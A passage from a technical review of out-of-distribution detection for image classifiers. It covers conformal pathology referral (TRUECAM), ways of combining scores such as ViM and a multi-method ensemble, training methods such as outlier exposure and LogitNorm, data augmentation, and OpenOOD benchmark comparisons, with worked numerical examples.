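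Meiri and colleagues conclude that the best strategy depends on the task and the model, especially on how much data the user can tolerate losing. The consequences of errors also matter. Of 661 OOD samples that ODIN missed, the classifier labelled 659 as harmless, even though the OOD traffic in this test was largely malware.

The results would be much worse on a network where unknown traffic is rare. If only one input in 1,000 were OOD, the ODIN threshold that gave a 30% rejection rate in the test would still flag 18% of normal traffic, and fewer than one alarm in 200 would be correct. Changing the threshold to reject 30% of all inputs would discard even more normal traffic. The rejection rate is easy to set because it requires no labels, but an operator can infer little about errors from it without knowing roughly how much of the traffic is OOD.

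### Referring cancer slides to pathologists

TRUECAM, which its developers presented in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in June 2026, combines an OOD detector with a conformal guarantee on the diagnosis. The software wraps around an existing model that identifies subtypes of lung cancer from digitally scanned tissue slides. According to PolyU (2026), the Hong Kong university that led the work with Vanderbilt, TRUECAM detects slides outside the model's scope, removes ambiguous regions from the remaining slides, and applies conformal prediction to keep diagnostic errors within a set limit. It refers uncertain cases to pathologists.

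Conformal prediction uses the same ranking argument as conformal p-values. It computes a p-value for each possible diagnosis and keeps every diagnosis whose p-value is above, say, 5%. For an exchangeable slide, the set contains the correct diagnosis with a probability of at least 95%. If the set contains two subtypes, the system can refer the slide to a pathologist.

The guarantee holds only for slides that are exchangeable with the calibration slides. A slide of a different organ, or from a laboratory that uses another staining method, may break this assumption, and the model may still make a confident prediction. Removing such slides first with the OOD detector makes the guarantee more credible for the rest, but does not fully restore it, because the detector also relies on a threshold and will miss some of them.

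Vanderbilt Health reports that the team tested the TRUECAM wrapper on five pathology models, using slides from two research consortia and a Hong Kong hospital, along with a specially assembled set of out-of-scope images. It says TRUECAM reliably detected out-of-scope inputs and met preset accuracy targets. These are the developers' own claims, and the two institutions' announcements do not include the share of slides referred to pathologists.

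Judging an accuracy target requires knowing that share. Suppose ordinary conformal prediction with a 95% guarantee returns a single subtype for 80% of slides and both subtypes for the other 20%. A set with both subtypes always contains the right one, so all the errors, up to 5% of all slides, fall among the slides with a single answer. The error rate on those slides can then be as high as 6.25%. If the system returned a single subtype for only half of the slides, that rate could reach 10% without violating the guarantee.

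## Combining scores and pairing them with special training

Moving the threshold doesn't change how a score ranks inputs. To improve the ranking, a developer can combine several scores into one, or train the classifier so that an existing score works better.

### Why raw scores cannot simply be added

Suppose a developer adds the maximum softmax probability to the Mahalanobis score. On held-out ID images, the softmax score averages 0.95 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the Mahalanobis score averages −1,000 with a standard deviation of 50. A new image scores 0.70 and −1,150, so the sum is −1,149.3. The softmax score can change this sum by at most 1, so the sum ranks images almost exactly as the Mahalanobis score alone does.

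The usual remedy is to express each score in standard deviations from its average on ID data:

z(x) = (S(x) − mean of S on ID data) / (standard deviation of S on ID data)

The new image then gets −2.5 for the softmax score and −3 for the Mahalanobis score, and both contribute to the total of −5.5. Graham and colleagues treated the 200 reconstruction errors of their diffusion detector this way before averaging them. Another option is to convert each score into a conformal p-value, which lies between 0 and 1. This loses some information about extreme inputs, because every input that scores below all 999 calibration inputs gets the same p-value of 0.001.

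Even on a common scale, the sum of two scores isn't guaranteed to work better than either score alone. Suppose two normalized scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and OOD inputs score 2 lower than ID inputs on average. Each score alone has an AUROC of 92.1%. If the scores vary independently within each group, the gap between the groups doubles in the sum, but the standard deviation grows only by a factor of √2, so the AUROC rises to 97.7%. If their correlation within each group is 0.8, the AUROC rises only to 93.2%, because the second score mostly repeats the first.

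Adding a weak score can make detection worse. If the second score is independent but has a gap of only 0.5, the equal-weight sum has an AUROC of 89.4%, which is lower than the first score's alone. Giving the weak score less weight would raise the AUROC to as much as 92.8%. But a developer needs OOD data to find out which score is weak, and that can vary with the kind of OOD input.

Li and colleagues tested the simple sum on real networks with a baseline called Hybrid-Add, which adds the normalized Mahalanobis and maximum softmax scores. With ImageNet as the ID data, Hybrid-Add beat either score alone on textures for some networks, but it had no clear advantage on iNaturalist photographs or ImageNet-OOD. Adding the scores also cannot help when an OOD input has the same features as an ID input.

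### ViM

ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, combines features and logits by inventing one more class. Wang and colleagues treat "OOD" as an extra class whose logit depends on how much of the feature vector lies outside the directions in which training features usually vary. *In or Out?* (2023), a study of ImageNet tests for OOD detection, sets out the calculation:

1. Shift all feature vectors so that the new origin is the point where the classifier's logits are all zero, or as close to zero as possible.
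2. Find the D directions along which the shifted training features are largest, as in PCA. They span the principal space.
3. For a new input, take the part of its shifted features that lies outside the principal space. The length of this part is the residual, r(x).
4. Multiply the residual by a constant α to get the virtual logit, and append it to the real logits.
5. Apply the softmax. The probability of the virtual class measures how OOD the input is.

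The constant α puts the residual on the scale of the logits:

α = (sum of the largest logits of the training images) / (sum of their residuals)

If the largest logit averages 10 on training images and the residual averages 4, α is 2.5. The virtual logit then has the same average as the largest real logit.

ViM is also a sum of two scores, although the extra class hides this. The probability of the virtual class is e^(αr) / (e^(αr) + Σ e^(f_k)), which rises and falls with αr − log Σ e^(f_k). With the sign reversed so that a higher score means "more like the training data", ViM therefore ranks inputs by

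S(x) = energy score − α · r(x)

With α = 2.5, an image with an energy score of 10 and a residual of 4 scores 0. An image with the same energy score but a residual of 5 scores −2.5, and one with a residual of 4 but an energy score of 7 scores −3. ViM can therefore flag an input for a large residual, a low energy score, or a moderate shift in both.

The constant α matches the averages of the two terms but not their spread. If energy scores vary a lot between images and residuals vary little, the energy term will still dominate the ranking.

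*Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Rakotoarivony, 2025) uses FPR95 to compare ViM with energy on two ImageNet classifiers, a convolutional network (BiT) and a vision transformer (ViT).

| OOD set | BiT, energy | BiT, ViM | ViT, energy | ViT, ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 75.0% | 55.1% | 6.0% | 2.6% |
| Places | 73.2% | 67.9% | 45.3% | 50.4% |
| SUN | 60.8% | 57.8% | 37.1% | 39.5% |
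| Textures | 73.9% | 4.6% | 28.1% | 20.1% |

The residual greatly lowered the error on textures with BiT, but raised it on both sets of scenes with the ViT. Zhang and colleagues found a similar split between easy (far-OOD) and hard (near-OOD) inputs in their OpenOOD results. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, ViM had a higher AUROC than energy on far-OOD inputs (92.7% against 89.5%) but a lower one on near-OOD inputs (72.1% against 75.9%). On CIFAR-100, its AUROC was two points higher than energy's on far-OOD inputs and six points lower on near-OOD inputs. Near-OOD images probably vary along much the same directions as the training images, in which case the residual adds mostly noise to the energy score.

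### PCA error with energy

Guan and colleagues combine energy with their PCA error of the features. They divide this error by the length of the feature vector, which makes it a proportion that does not depend on the size of the network's activations. A simple way to combine the two scores is to multiply the energy score by one minus the error. Two images that both have an energy score of 12, with errors of 0.24 and 0.27, would score 9.1 and 8.8. The PCA error then determines the ranking of inputs with similar energy but rarely reverses the order of inputs whose energies differ greatly.

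In Rakotoarivony's comparison, a method labelled only "PCA" and attributed to Guan and colleagues had an average AUROC of 53.1% with BiT and 85.7% with the ViT, compared with 83.8% and 93.3% for energy. These low figures look more like results for the PCA error alone, which Guan and colleagues describe as weak, than for the fused score. If they are for the fused score, fusion made energy much worse on both networks.

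### The multi-method ensemble

Rakotoarivony's own method, the Multi-Method Ensemble (MME), multiplies scores instead of adding them, which avoids part of the scale problem. Suppose two scores are 0.9 and 20 for one image and 0.5 and 25 for another. The sums are 20.9 and 25.5, so the second image ranks higher. Writing the first score as a percentage changes the sums to 110 and 75, which reverses the order. The products are 18 and 12.5, or 1,800 and 1,250 with percentages, so the first image ranks higher either way.

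All the factors have to be positive, since the product of two very low scores such as −3 and −4 would otherwise be a high one. MME has four ingredients:

- the energy score after SCALE has enlarged the features;
- the ViM score after VRA has edited the features (VRA caps high activations as ReAct does, but also suppresses low ones and amplifies those in between);
- a score for how close the unedited features are to the nearest class average;
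- a factor of 2 if the nearest class average and the largest logit belong to the same class, and 1 if they don't.

The first two go into an exponent to make them positive. They are still added there, so their relative scale matters as much as in an ordinary sum.

The last ingredient is whether the nearest class average and the largest logit pick the same class. Rakotoarivony found that, with the ViT, they agreed on 90% of ImageNet images, about 65% of scenes, and only 43% of iNaturalist photographs and textures. With BiT, they agreed on 74% of ImageNet images and between 32% and 52% of the images in each of the four OOD sets. Disagreement is therefore evidence that an image is OOD. Adding this factor to the class-average score lowered its FPR95 from 33.5% to 32.2% on the ViT.

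Rakotoarivony also offers a proof that combining scores helps. It measures separation by V(S), the average score of ID inputs minus the average score of OOD inputs. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how strongly the two scores vary together. If the covariance is at least as high on ID inputs as on OOD inputs, and the scores are scaled so that their OOD averages are at least 1, then

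V(S₁ · S₂) ≥ the larger of V(S₁) and V(S₂)

The covariance condition held for every pair of the six scores tested on the ViT. The covariance between energy and ViM, for example, was 5.6 on ID images and 4.2 on OOD images.

The inequality is correct, but it doesn't imply better detection, because V(S) doesn't measure ranking. Doubling a score doubles V(S) and leaves the AUROC unchanged. The AUROC can even fall when all the theorem's conditions hold. Suppose the first score is 2 for every ID input and 1 for every OOD input, which separates them perfectly, and the second is 1 or 4 with equal probability, regardless of the input. The product is then 2 or 8 for ID inputs and 1 or 4 for OOD inputs. The difference between the averages grows from 1 to 2.5, consistent with the theorem, but the AUROC falls from 100% to 75%, because an ID input with a score of 2 now ranks below an OOD input with a score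 of 4.

The case for MME therefore depends on its results, which are FPR95 values averaged over four OOD sets for ImageNet and six for CIFAR.

| Network and ID data | Maximum logit | ViM | Best earlier method | MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT, ImageNet | 70.5% | 46.4% | 33.2% (ASH-S) | 27.6% |
| ViT, ImageNet | 30.6% | 28.2% | 27.1% (VRA) | 26.1% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 29.6% | 16.5% | 16.5% (ViM) | 15.6% |
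| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 68.6% | 38.4% | 38.4% (ViM) | 29.0% |

The improvement is large in two cases and about one point in the other two. With the ViT, MME had the lowest error only on textures. Its main advantage is consistency. MME was the best on average with both BiT and the ViT, while ASH-S, the best earlier method with BiT, had an average FPR95 of 93.8% with the ViT. A developer who cannot test on the right OOD data might accept a somewhat smaller gain for that consistency.

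The CIFAR results are weaker evidence because they include a resized version of the LSUN scenes. Zhang and colleagues left this version out of OpenOOD because its resizing artifacts make the images trivial to detect.

Adding GEN to MME on the ViT worsened FPR95 from 26.1% to 29.8%, and adding either of two other scores left it practically unchanged. Rakotoarivony's explanation is that a score with no new information can break the covariance condition. The results also fit the simpler explanation, from the sum of two normally distributed scores, that a correlated score adds little and a weaker one can make the combined score worse.

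### Ensembles of networks

A developer can also keep one score and average over several networks. *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) trained several ResNet-50s separately on ImageNet. Using four networks instead of one raised the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability by 1.2 to 1.7 points on each of four OOD sets, for example from 80.5% to 82.1% on textures. Adding the second network produced most of the gain. Running four networks takes four times as much compute, whereas ReAct improves detection far more on the same kind of network with almost no extra compute.

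Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection via Deep Multi-Comprehension Ensemble*, attribute the small gains to a lack of variety among the ensemble's members. Networks that differ only in their random starting weights or in the data held out learn similar features, so they overlap much as two highly correlated scores do. Xu and colleagues instead train the members on different tasks, and report better detection than both an ordinary ensemble and a single network of comparable size.

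### Training on outliers

Training-based methods leave the score as it is and change the network that produces it. Outlier exposure does this with a second dataset of outliers, which has no labels that the classifier needs to learn. Li and colleagues give the loss, which in the notation used for the classifier's probabilities is

L = average over ID data of [−log p(y | x)] + α · average over outliers of [−(1/K) Σ log p(k | x′)]

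The first term is the usual cross-entropy. The second, weighted by α, is the cross-entropy between the network's output for an outlier x′ and equal probabilities for all K classes. With ten classes, the second term is 4.15 if the network gives one class 91% and each of the others 1%. It reaches its minimum, 2.30, when every class gets 10%. Training therefore pushes the network's output on outliers toward equal probabilities.

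Outlier exposure pairs naturally with the maximum softmax probability, which is lowest when all classes are equally probable. A detector trained this way needs nothing extra in use. The outliers stand in for the unknown p_OOD in the ideal score, so the method should work best on OOD inputs that resemble them.

OpenOOD's results support this. For CIFAR classifiers, Zhang and colleagues used outliers from 597 ImageNet classes. None of these classes appears in the OOD test sets, but one of the near-OOD sets, TinyImageNet, also comes from ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, outlier exposure raised the near-OOD AUROC of the softmax score from 80.3% to 88.3%, far above every other method. On far-OOD inputs such as digits and textures, it reached 81.4%, below the 82.4% that nearest neighbours achieved on an ordinary network trained without outliers. On ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, outlier exposure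 raised AUROC by 1.5 points on near-OOD inputs and lowered it by 1.1 points on far-OOD inputs.

It is difficult to keep the training outliers separate from the test data. In the first version of OpenOOD, the two shared classes, which turned the test into ordinary supervised classification. Zhang and colleagues did not test outlier exposure on the full ImageNet because they found it difficult to collect outliers that do not overlap with the test sets.

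### What outlier exposure costs

A network trained to be unsure about outliers may also become unsure about unfamiliar-looking images of the classes it knows. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without outlier exposure, using the same 597 outlier classes and α = 0.5. They tested both versions on covariate-shifted images of the CIFAR-10 classes. These came from two other datasets, STL-10 and CINIC-10, and from CIFAR-10-C, which contains CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of damage such as noise, blur and fog.

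Outlier exposure improved detection on most of the OOD sets, though not on handwritten digits. But it lowered accuracy on the covariate-shifted images by more than 10 points. Li and colleagues report that accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images also fell significantly. In OpenOOD, which uses nearly the same training set-up, it fell only from 95.1% to 94.6%.

Part of the damage may come from using ImageNet pictures as outliers. The STL-10 images and many of those in CINIC-10 also come from ImageNet, so the network may have learned to associate the look of ImageNet pictures with uncertainty. This can't explain a loss on CIFAR-10-C, whose images are corrupted versions of the original test set. A developer who expects new cameras or bad weather should therefore measure accuracy under those conditions before adopting outlier exposure.

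### Training without real outliers

Several methods try to get a similar benefit from the ID data alone.

LogitNorm, from 2022, removes an incentive for overconfidence. Suppose a training image has a logit of 2 for the correct class and 1 for the only other class. Its cross-entropy is 0.31. Multiplying both logits by five reduces it to 0.007, although the network's answer is the same and was already right. Ordinary training can therefore keep lowering the loss by lengthening the logit vector. LogitNorm divides the logits by the vector's length before computing the loss:

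f(x) / (T · ‖f(x)‖)

where T is a fixed temperature. The logits (2, 1) and (10, 5) both become (0.89, 0.45), divided by T, and have the same loss. Only the direction of the vector then matters in training. LogitNorm is normally used with the maximum softmax probability.

CIDER trains a network to produce features suited to a distance score, usually the nearest-neighbour distance. It scales the features to length 1, so that they lie on a sphere, and gives each class a representative point on it. One part of its loss pulls the features of each image towards the point for its class, and another pushes the points of different classes apart. This spacing lets an input that falls between two classes be farther from both. If two classes are 30 degrees apart on a circle, anything between them is within 15 degrees of one of them, whereas an input between classes on opposite sides can be 90 degrees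 from both.

VOS (virtual outlier synthesis) and NPOS (non-parametric outlier synthesis) generate their own outliers as feature vectors, which takes much less computation than generating images. VOS fits a Gaussian to the features of each class, as the Mahalanobis score does, and draws samples from its sparse outer region. It then trains the network to give these samples lower energy scores than real ID features, so the energy score is the obvious choice for detection. NPOS doesn't assume a Gaussian, and instead generates outliers around ID features that are far from their nearest neighbours. In OpenOOD's version, NPOS and CIDER train the network without a final classification layer, so there are no logits and the detector has to use feature distances.

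### How much the training adds

A fair test of such training compares the same kind of score on a specially trained network and an ordinary one. The table shows this comparison using AUROCs from Zhang and colleagues, with each method's usual score. In each cell, the first figure is for ordinary training and the second is for the special method.

| Method | Usual score | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | ImageNet-200, far-OOD | ImageNet-1K, near-OOD |
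|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | Maximum softmax | 88.0%, 94.8% | 90.1%, 89.0% | Not tested |
| LogitNorm | Maximum softmax | 88.0%, 92.3% | 90.1%, 93.0% | 76.0%, 74.6% |
| CIDER | Nearest neighbours | 90.6%, 90.7% | 93.2%, 90.7% | 71.1%, 69.0% |
| VOS | Energy | 87.6%, 87.7% | 90.9%, 91.0% | Not tested |
| NPOS | Nearest neighbours | 90.6%, 89.8% | 93.2%, 94.5% | Not tested |

Outlier exposure and LogitNorm clearly improved the softmax score on CIFAR-10. The changes from VOS were smaller than the variation between training runs. CIDER and NPOS started from a stronger score, which left less room for improvement, and each made that score worse in at least one column.

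Zhang and colleagues conclude that training methods do best on small datasets and post-hoc methods on large ones. On CIFAR-10, the best methods that train without outliers beat the best post-hoc scores by about two points on near-OOD inputs and three on far-OOD inputs. The lead is less consistent on CIFAR-100, where VOS had a near-OOD AUROC of 80.9%, compared with 81.1% for the maximum logit on an ordinary network.

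On the full ImageNet, ASH on an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 had the highest AUROCs in the main comparison, with 78.2% on near-OOD inputs and 95.7% on far-OOD inputs. LogitNorm raised the softmax score's far-OOD AUROC from 85.2% to 91.5%, but switching to ASH gained more and required no special training. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the more complicated training methods need larger networks or longer training. Their set-up may also have put these methods at a disadvantage. Where no official ImageNet model was available, they trained an ordinary network for 30 more epochs at a low learning rate, which may be too little to change its features much.

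Most training methods reduced ID accuracy by less than one percentage point, but a few reduced it much more. CSI, which trains the network to tell images from altered copies of themselves, reached 61.6% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 77.3% for ordinary training.

### Data augmentation

The best near-OOD result on ImageNet came from AugMix, a data augmentation method designed to make classifiers more robust to covariate shift, not to detect OOD inputs. During training, it mixes several randomly altered versions of each picture. Zhang and colleagues combined AugMix and five other augmentation methods with post-hoc scores on a ResNet-50. The figures for the scores are near-OOD AUROCs.

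| Training | Maximum softmax | ReAct | ASH | ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.02% | 77.38% | 78.17% | 76.18% |
| StyleAugment | 75.78% | 76.70% | 78.21% | 74.68% |
| RandAugment | 76.60% | 78.30% | 79.81% | 76.90% |
| AugMix | 77.49% | 79.94% | 82.16% | 77.63% |
| DeepAugment | 76.67% | 78.43% | 79.14% | 76.77% |
| PixMix | 76.86% | 79.12% | 78.92% | 77.44% |
| RegMixup | 77.04% | 77.68% | 78.45% | 76.68% |

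AugMix improved detection by 1.5 points with the softmax score and 4.0 with ASH. It also raised ID accuracy, so unlike outlier exposure it has no obvious drawback. Zhang and colleagues suggest that augmentation makes the network rely less on patterns that happen to go with a class, such as fine textures. An OOD image that shares only those patterns would then activate the network less. The gain was much smaller for far-OOD inputs, where ASH rose only from 95.7% to 96.1%.

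They also conclude that strong post-hoc scores amplify the benefit of augmentation. That is true of AugMix, RandAugment and DeepAugment, but PixMix and RegMixup improved the softmax score more than ASH. The ImageNet-200 results contradict the conclusion more strongly. RegMixup, which trains on blends of two pictures, gave the best softmax result there, raising it from 83.3% to 84.1%, but it reduced ASH from 82.4% to 79.4%. A developer who chose the augmentation method by its softmax result and then deployed ASH would have had the worst ASH result of the six.

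The gain from AugMix with ASH was also only half a point on ImageNet-200. The 82.16% figure comes from a single network, because Zhang and colleagues repeated the training three times on the smaller datasets but not on the full ImageNet. How training and score are paired seems to matter at least as much as either one alone, which agrees with *One Model, Many Behaviors*.

### Synthetic outliers for image-text models

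More recent work has applied outlier synthesis to CLIP, a model that maps pictures and texts into the same feature space and can classify a picture by comparing it with the class names. NegLabel, a 2024 detector, adds thousands of "negative labels", words unrelated to the ID classes, and computes what share of a picture's total similarity is to the class names. An OOD picture should match some negative labels better.

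Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, improve this detector with artificial pictures that closely resemble ID ones. Their method, SynOOD, works as follows:

1. A language model that accepts pictures lists what an ImageNet photograph shows besides its main subject. For a panda, the list might include bamboo, leaves and a railing.
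2. A diffusion model redraws the photograph using this list as its prompt.
3. An ordinary ResNet-50 computes the energy score of the result. The method adjusts the diffusion model's starting noise to lower that score, and repeats the process three times. The panda gradually gives way to its surroundings.
4. About 50,000 such pictures, together with as many real ones, serve to train a small extra layer on top of CLIP's image features. The synthetic pictures also serve to adjust the features of about half of the negative labels.

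The energy score thus guides the making of the outliers, while the detector itself uses the similarity share.

With ImageNet as the ID data, SynOOD lowered NegLabel's average FPR95 over four OOD sets from 25.4% to 14.3%. Nearly all of the improvement came from Places, where FPR95 fell from 35.6% to 12.1%, and textures, where it fell from 43.6% to 22.9%. Energy guidance contributed substantially, as the average was 21.9% when images were generated directly from the negative labels. The paper's claim of an 11-point reduction uses NegLabel as the baseline. SynOOD's lead over CSP, the strongest rival in the paper's comparison, is about 3 points, since CSP had an average FPR95 of 17.5%.

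SynOOD is designed to detect OOD images that closely resemble ID ones, but its near-OOD results are less impressive. Its AUROC on near-OOD sets was 77.6%, up from 75.5% for NegLabel but well below the 82.2% that Zhang and colleagues got from AugMix with ASH. On far-OOD sets, SynOOD and AugMix with ASH were nearly equal, at 96.2% and 96.1%. The comparison is rough because the ResNet-50 used with AugMix was trained on all 1.2 million ImageNet training images, while SynOOD adapted CLIP with only 50,000, and SynOOD's near-OOD average includes one additional dataset.

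## How the kinds of score compare on the same tests

Researchers who propose a detector usually choose their own networks, OOD sets and tuning data, so results from different papers are hard to compare. Zhang and colleagues charted the test set-ups of more than 100 papers and found no consistent pattern. Their benchmark, OpenOOD v1.5 (first posted in 2023, revised in December 2024), keeps these choices the same for 40 methods.

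### The design of OpenOOD v1.5

The benchmark has four in-distribution datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-1K and its subset ImageNet-200. For ImageNet-1K, Zhang and colleagues tested post-hoc scores on a pretrained ResNet-50. For each of the other three, they trained a ResNet-18 three times and averaged the results.

Each ID dataset comes with a near-OOD and a far-OOD group. For CIFAR-10, the near-OOD sets are CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and the far-OOD sets are handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. For ImageNet, the near-OOD sets are NINCO and SSB-hard, which has 49,000 images from 980 classes of a larger ImageNet collection. The far-OOD sets are iNaturalist, textures and OpenImage-O, a varied set of web photographs. Zhang and colleagues removed more than 2,500 images from the TinyImageNet and scene sets because they showed CIFAR classes. Every near-OOD group includes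 a set from the same source as the ID data, so that a detector can't succeed just by noticing a different style of picture.

Many scores have settings to tune, and earlier researchers often tuned them on the test outliers. OpenOOD instead tunes them on separate validation outliers, using 1,000 TinyImageNet pictures from 20 held-out classes for the CIFAR tests and 1,763 OpenImage-O pictures for the ImageNet tests. It then runs the final test with the setting that gave the highest AUROC on these pictures. This is much fairer than tuning on the test data, but the validation outliers still come from the same collections as some of the test outliers. A user without validation outliers like these will probably get somewhat worse results from any score that needs tuning.

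### The post-hoc results

The table gives AUROCs for seven post-hoc scores from the December 2024 revision.

| Score | ImageNet-1K, near-OOD | ImageNet-1K, far-OOD | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | CIFAR-10, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 76.02% | 85.23% | 88.03% | 90.73% |
| Energy | 75.89% | 89.47% | 87.58% | 91.21% |
| Mahalanobis | 55.44% | 74.25% | 84.20% | 89.72% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 76.99% | 86.38% | 89.80% | 92.20% |
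| Nearest neighbours | 71.10% | 90.18% | 90.64% | 92.96% |
| ViM | 72.08% | 92.68% | 88.68% | 93.48% |
| ASH | 78.17% | 95.74% | 75.27% | 78.49% |

On ImageNet, newer scores have improved detection of far-OOD inputs much more than detection of near-OOD inputs. ASH beats the 2016 softmax score by 10.5 points on far-OOD inputs but by only 2.2 points on near-OOD inputs. Nearest neighbours and ViM do worse than softmax on near-OOD inputs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that researchers mostly designed their scores with far-OOD sets in mind.

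On CIFAR-10, nearest neighbours has the highest near-OOD AUROC of all the post-hoc scores, and ASH comes last of the seven in both columns. The two halves of the table differ in both data and network, but ImageNet-200 helps separate their effects because it combines ImageNet pictures with a ResNet-18. There, nearest neighbours again has a lower near-OOD AUROC than softmax (81.6% against 83.3%), and ASH again does well on far-OOD inputs (93.9%). The reversal therefore seems to come more from the data than from the size of the network.

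### What newer tests have added

The poor result for plain Mahalanobis on ImageNet comes from one ResNet-50, and variants of the score have since done very well on other networks. Müller and Hein found this for Mahalanobis++, which scales the features to unit length, in tests of 44 models. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* later compared 21 scores on 47 ImageNet models and eight OOD sets. Mahalanobis++ was the best score in 34% of the 376 combinations of model and OOD set, and plain Mahalanobis was best in 6%.

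Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, built a harder test from labelling errors in ImageNet. An earlier project had re-examined all 50,000 validation images and left 2,597 without any of the 1,000 class labels. Annotators checked these again, using reverse image search and descriptions from a language model, and kept 655 that clearly show something outside the 1,000 classes. One shows a small fish called a Denison barb, which ImageNet had originally labelled "electric ray".

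Rozumnyi and colleagues ran 21 post-hoc scores on eight classifiers trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet. A version of Mahalanobis with unit-length features was best on six of the eight. The lowest FPR95 was 64.4%, from the relative version on DINOv3, a network with seven billion parameters. On a ResNet-50, the best score accepted 80.2% of the OOD images.

The best score beat the runner-up by only 2.1 points on the ResNet-50 and 2.8 on DINOv3. With 655 images, an FPR95 of 64% has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the test is better evidence that all the scores perform poorly than that any one of them is best. The error rates also don't estimate how often a detector would miss an ordinary new class, because ImageNet's labellers had misjudged all of these images. The training images went through a similar labelling process and probably contain similar mistakes. If so, the classifiers have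 learned to put some of these objects in the wrong class.

### Why the order changes with the network

Zhang and colleagues also ran post-hoc scores on two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T. Both are about five points more accurate than the ResNet-50, but they did not detect OOD inputs noticeably better. ASH and ReAct, the two best scores on the ResNet-50, did much worse on the transformers, while relative Mahalanobis did much better.

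Each score depends on a property of the features that varies between networks, such as the pattern of activations for ASH or a roughly Gaussian shape for Mahalanobis. Zhang and colleagues suspect that transformers show little advantage because researchers tailored most post-hoc scores to convolutional networks.

The training recipe can also change how the scores rank. *One Model, Many Behaviors* compared 21 scores on 56 ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet. Recipes that blend training images, such as MixUp and CutMix, compressed the features and narrowed the range of the largest logits, so ID and OOD inputs overlapped more. SCALE and ReAct did much worse on the most accurate models, while GEN hardly changed. The Gram score, which uses correlations between activations in many layers, was also stable, but its near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet in OpenOOD was only 61.7%.

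The study also tested the common belief that more accurate classifiers make better detectors. Among models with accuracy up to 76.2%, that of the standard ResNet-50, the rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38. Among more accurate models it was −0.08, too weak to be of practical use for predicting detection. Most of the less accurate models had been trained to resist adversarial attacks, so the positive correlation among them may reflect that training more than accuracy itself.

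Two scores can rank in opposite orders on two OOD sets, even with the same network, because they detect different kinds of outlier. In the half-moon example of Kaur and colleagues, the artificial OOD points form three clusters: one near the class boundary, one far from all the training data, and one away from each class but inside the overall spread of the data. The PCA error missed the cluster near the boundary. Mahalanobis distance from the mean of all the training data detected only the distant cluster, which the softmax score missed. A score based on whether an input's nearest neighbours share a label missed both clusters away from the boundary. A detector that combined all four scores caught 99.6% of the OOD points while accepting 95% of ID points.

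### A comparison based on ranks

An average AUROC can hide such reversals because one easy or difficult OOD set may dominate it. *A Systematic Analysis*, first published in November 2025, compares scores by rank instead. It covers four ID datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broad classes, and TinyImageNet) and two main networks. One is VGG-13, an older convolutional design trained from scratch, and the other is a fine-tuned vision transformer. A later revision compares 22 scores.

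The analysis ranks the scores separately in each test condition, such as one OOD set with one trained network. The Friedman test then checks whether the average ranks differ by more than chance would explain. For k scores and N conditions, its statistic is

Q = 12N / (k(k + 1)) × Σ (average rank − (k + 1)/2)²

If three scores have average ranks of 1.25, 2 and 2.75 over four conditions, the Friedman statistic Q is 4.5. This is below the usual 5% limit of about 6, so the differences could be due to chance. The same averages over eight conditions give a Q of 9, which is above the limit. If the Friedman test shows a significant difference, Conover's test compares the scores two at a time. The result is a top group of scores whose differences aren't significant, rather than a single best score. Using ranks stops an unusual dataset from dominating, but it discards the size of the differences, so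 a lead of 0.1 points counts as much as a lead of 10.

The study measures performance with risk-coverage curves, which track how many errors a detector accepts as it takes inputs from the highest score down. The revision treats two tasks separately. In the misclassification task, the errors are ID inputs that the classifier gets wrong. In the OOD task, the errors are OOD inputs, and the study leaves out misclassified ID inputs so that detecting them doesn't improve a score's result. One of the study's two measures, AUGRC, averages the share of all inputs that the detector has wrongly accepted. In the OOD task, AUGRC ranks the scores in the same order as AUROC would.

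It also sorts the OOD sets into near, mid and far groups by their distance from the ID data in CLIP's feature space. For CIFAR-10, house numbers are in the mid group, and textures and scenes are in the far group.

| Task | VGG-13 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassified ID inputs | GEN, maximum softmax | GEN, maximum softmax |
| Near-OOD | Energy, maximum logit | No clear leader |
| Mid-OOD | CTM, fDBD, energy | Kernel PCA error |
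| Far-OOD | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide | pNML, ViM and its residual |

The table lists the scores that appeared most consistently in the revision's top groups. CTM compares the direction of an input's features with a typical direction for each class, NNGuide combines logits with the similarity to stored training features, and pNML is another score based on the classifier's output. In the table, probability scores are best at finding misclassified inputs on both networks. On the convolutional network, scores based on the geometry of the features overtake them as the OOD inputs become less like the training data.

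The transformer results are less settled. The abstract of the first version described GradNorm and kernel PCA error as consistently competitive on transformers. GradNorm uses the size of the gradients that an input produces in the network. In the revision, kernel PCA error is in the top group for three of the four ID datasets on mid-OOD inputs. GradNorm makes only one top group without projection, but four when the study first projects the features onto the main directions of the predicted class.

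Kernel PCA error's lead on mid-OOD inputs also depends on which datasets are in that group. For the three CIFAR-based ID datasets, the group includes the resized LSUN scenes, which are easy to detect because of their artifacts.

The top groups may be smaller than the data justify. The 22 scores form 231 pairs, and the revision does not adjust its main pairwise tests for that number. If all the scores were equally good, about 12 of 231 separate tests at the 5% level would show a difference by chance. Switching the metric to FPR95 increased the average top group from 2.5 scores to 4.1, though the original winner stayed in the group in 83% of cases.

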